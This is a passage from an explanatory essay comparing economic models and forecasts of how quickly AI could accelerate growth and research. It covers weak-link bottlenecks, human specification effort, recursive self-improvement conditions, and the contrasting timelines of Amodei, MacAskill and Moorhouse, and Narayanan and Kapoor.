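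The formula also keeps everyone in their old job, whereas in Binder's argument about robots, displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. Suppose an economy has two equally important tasks, with half the workers in each, and AI takes over one of them. If the displaced workers could do the other task just as well, and needed no scarce equipment for it, they would double that task's output, and total output would rise to about 2.4 times its original level even with an elasticity of 0.2. The 19% gain therefore depends on displaced workers being unable to do the remaining work, as when an accountant can't become a useful electrician. That assumption is reasonable over one year but less so over twenty.

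Jones's evidence for weak links comes from history. A desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year, as it has since the 1870s. In the slides for Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, information technology's share of output has stayed between about 3% and 4.5% since the 1980s, because falling prices offset the growing number of computers. This is good evidence that one very cheap input doesn't transform an economy while people still do most of the other tasks, but weaker evidence about a technology that might take over those tasks too.

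Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had kept machines on the tasks they already did in 1950, 87% of the later growth in productivity would not have happened, even with the same improvements in machines. Most of the gain came from giving machines new tasks. A generally capable AI could extend machines to new tasks far faster than earlier inventions did.

Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. If AI continues the pattern of the whole private economy, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the entire economy behaves like the computer industry, which automated unusually fast, growth keeps accelerating until income in the model becomes infinite around 2060. No real economy can do that, but the result shows what happens in the model once machines take over the last weak links. The numbers are preliminary, partly because they asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks firms had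 automated in each year. In their January draft, they estimated that machine productivity had grown at least five percentage points a year faster than worker productivity, but by March they had lowered this to three.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that the model spreads new ideas over all tasks, whereas firms would aim their research at their bottlenecks. Coey also objects that the model leaves out digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human workforce, but admits that suggesting such changes is easier than building a model that includes them.

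In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) built a model in which advances in one field help research in others and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation where AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads quickly enough. Both groups accept that weak links matter, and they disagree mainly about how fast AI can take over the remaining ones.

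### How much work would be left for people

People would still have to tell AI what they want and decide whether they have got it. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models how much of their time this would take. A project consists of E decisions. A fraction ν of them are novel, meaning that the AI can't reliably predict what the person wants, so the person has to specify each one. People also spend time on checking the output (v), correcting mistakes (c) and dividing up the work (d). Total human effort is

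H = (ν + v + c + d) × E

If 10% of 10,000 decisions are novel and the other three terms add up to 0.05, people do as much work as it would take to specify 1,500 decisions. Better AI lowers the sum in brackets, but human work still grows in proportion to the project's size unless all four terms fall to zero.

Liang admits that this result is close to bookkeeping, because it follows almost directly from five assumptions:

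- Decisions are roughly independent of one another.
- Each is either novel or routine, and a constant fraction are novel.
- Checking means inspecting a share of the output.
- People know what they want before the work starts.
- The AI learns nothing during the project.

Several of these assumptions look too pessimistic for a generally capable AI. One instruction, such as "use the same fittings as in the last hospital", can settle thousands of later decisions, and machine-checked proofs can replace a lot of inspection. If an AI learned a client's preferences as it worked, it would ask fewer and fewer questions, and Liang calculates that the effort needed to specify a project might then grow only with the logarithm of its size. The assumption that people know what they want is too optimistic, since they often find out only by trying a prototype.

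Liang also uses "novelty" to mean both a wish that the AI can't guess and a discovery that nobody has made yet. Unknown wishes would remain a problem for even a very able AI. Discoveries would need a person only if AI couldn't make them, and a generally capable AI could make many. Liang's remaining argument is that discoveries build on each other, so more copies of an AI wouldn't help much, but a faster AI would. By Liang's own example, an AI that thought 100 times as fast as a researcher could do a year of such thinking in a few days.

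One version of the model covers teams whose members have to coordinate with each other and integrate everything their agents produce. In Liang's invented example, a project without AI takes 100 units of time with the best team size, 100 people. With agents that make each person ten times as productive, the best team has about 18 people and takes 55 units. Total human effort falls to about a tenth, but the project is only 1.8 times as fast, because each person's larger output gives every colleague more to integrate. If AI did all of that integration and people only had to coordinate their plans, the same formula would give a team of about 32 and a speed-up of 3.2.

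Liang supports the model with a 2025 METR trial of 16 experienced programmers working on tasks in their own codebases. They took 19% longer when they used AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. Agents have improved a lot since then, and a follow-up trial became unreliable because programmers refused to work without AI. The original trial still gives reason to distrust estimates based on how much faster people feel.

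### Whether AI progress feeds on itself

The speed-ups in the ten-year project stay fixed, but AI could improve during the project, partly through its own research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when this would become a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without more researchers or computing power.

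Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Let a be the percentage by which the yearly improvement in algorithms changes, directly, when existing algorithms are 1% better. Let b be the percentage by which it rises when AI is 1% more capable, and c the percentage by which AI's capability rises when algorithms are 1% better. Progress keeps accelerating when

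a + b × c > 1

Suppose a is 0.2, b is 1.2 and c is 0.5. The total, a + bc, is 0.8, so each round of improvement adds proportionally less than the one before, and progress gradually slows. If b rises to 2, the total is 1.2 and progress accelerates. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect a has been well below one, because good ideas become harder to find.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress becomes self-sustaining if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures how capable AI models are, makes AI research at least 15% more productive. The figure has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents, so by this estimate progress is not yet self-sustaining. But the effect seems to be growing, and the calculation relies on what AI companies report about their own engineers. METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026),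 a note by two of the same researchers, calls the calibration very loose and doesn't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. The largest uncertainty is how much a more capable AI speeds up the search for better algorithms.

The recent pace of AI progress isn't enough to settle the question. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows with a similar model that feedback can become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress accelerate, and that progress can be rapid without self-amplifying feedback. For example, rapid growth in spending on chips can make AI improve quickly.

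A speed-up could also be brief. Suppose training an AI involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any computing power, training would still need half as much as before. AI might also become much better at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result, without becoming much better at planning a building site. In the ten-year project, such an AI would mainly speed up design, which already takes only 0.2 years. To shorten the project much further, it would have to find better ways to test and build.

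### Where the forecasts divide

Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI could help biology and medicine make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He expects this "compressed 21st century" to begin once AI can design and direct research as well as analyse data. He also lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve:

- The outside world has its own speed, since cells and animals take time to grow.
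- Some questions lack data.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict.
- Laws, habits and people's consent constrain what anyone may do.
- Nothing can break the laws of physics.

He thinks intelligence can get around some of these limits in time, for example by finding laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals.

Liang argues that Amodei's forecast fits Amdahl's law if about 90% of scientific work is routine and 10% is a chain of insights that nobody can speed up. But those shares would cap the speed-up at tenfold, so a century of progress would take at least ten years, not five. If AI made the routine work ten times faster, which Liang considers plausible, the century would take 19 years. The 90% share is also an assumption, so the agreement with Amodei's forecast is not independent evidence for the forecast.

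MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect a century of technological progress in less than a decade across many fields. They start from the historical pattern that research effort has grown by about 4% a year while the rate of progress has stayed roughly steady. The extra effort has not sped up progress because researchers duplicate each other's work and ideas get harder to find. For progress to be ten times as fast, effort would first have to jump about 21-fold to overcome the duplication, then grow by 40% a year to keep up with the harder ideas. Together, the jump and the growth would multiply effort by about 620 over a decade. Without the initial jump, effort would have to double every year, multiplying it by about 1,000 over the same period.

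That is a small increase compared with recent growth in AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the total research effort AI can supply grows 25-fold a year. In their conservative scenario, it grows fivefold a year once AI matches human researchers. Over a decade, that would multiply effort by about ten million and produce more than 300 years of progress.

The calculation treats thinking as the only input to research. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that the need for experiments, equipment and physical labour would slow research down. In a footnote, they try a formula in which adding researchers helps much less, because some experiments have to be done in sequence. Ten million times the effort then makes progress only about 13 times as fast, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find, and they concede that the case is no longer clear. The forecast is therefore much less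 secure than the ten-million-fold increase in effort suggests.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to transform the economy over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products. Adoption takes time because firms have to reorganise before they gain much, and are cautious where mistakes can kill people. Electric motors took about 40 years to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around them. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, treats Narayanan and Kapoor's view as one serious possibility and continued acceleration as another.

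| Forecast | Pace | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 50–100 years of biology in 5–10 years | AI directs research, but some experiments stay slow |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | A century of technology in under 10 years | Research effort grows far faster than ideas get harder to find |
| Davidson and colleagues | Explosive growth within 6 years in a simulation | Research and output reinforce each other |
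| Jones and Tonetti | 2.5% growth by 2075, or an explosion around 2060 | People remain the weak links for a long time |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Decades | Organisations and laws change slowly |

These forecasts measure different things, so more than one could be right. Amodei predicts a similar speed-up to MacAskill and Moorhouse, but they disagree about where to expect it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the fastest progress in subjects such as mathematics and computer science, and say slow experiments would hold back drug development. Amodei expects a tenfold speed-up in medicine. That would require AI to find substitutes for many slow experiments, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast could come true even if no new drugs were developed.

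MacAskill and Moorhouse disagree with Jones and Tonetti about whether progress in one field can make up for the lack of it in another. They argue that overall progress is an average, so a century's worth of progress remains possible even if medicine and particle physics make none. Averaging works for counting discoveries. But new theorems don't make up for a missing electrical transformer, so the weak-link model is closer to the truth for a power station or a railway.

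The Davidson simulation and the Cunningham estimate seem to conflict less than their headlines suggest. Davidson and colleagues ask what would happen if AI did all software research, while Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much it helps now. Both could be right if AI still does far less than all of the research. The key assumption is that AI can take over the last parts of that research, including choosing which experiments are worth running.

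Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast about inventions and still expect most of the benefits to take decades to reach people. The two pairs disagree about whether faster invention also brings faster use. If AI supplies finished products that fit into existing firms, adoption could take a few years. If each firm has to reorganise its work, as factories did for electric motors, rapid invention might even slow adoption, because managers would hesitate to rebuild a plant around a machine that a better one could replace within months.

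Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Amodei about how long human constraints stay fixed. Amodei expects AI to help people improve clinical trials and other slow procedures. Narayanan and Kapoor think that safe use in fields like medicine has to come from experience, which builds up only as fast as patients are treated and mistakes happen. If a hospital needs to follow 1,000 patients for five years to learn whether a treatment is safe, AI can help recruit them sooner and notice problems earlier. It can shorten the five years only if doctors can trust an earlier sign, such as a blood test result, to predict later outcomes, and someone must first follow other patients long enough to show that it does.
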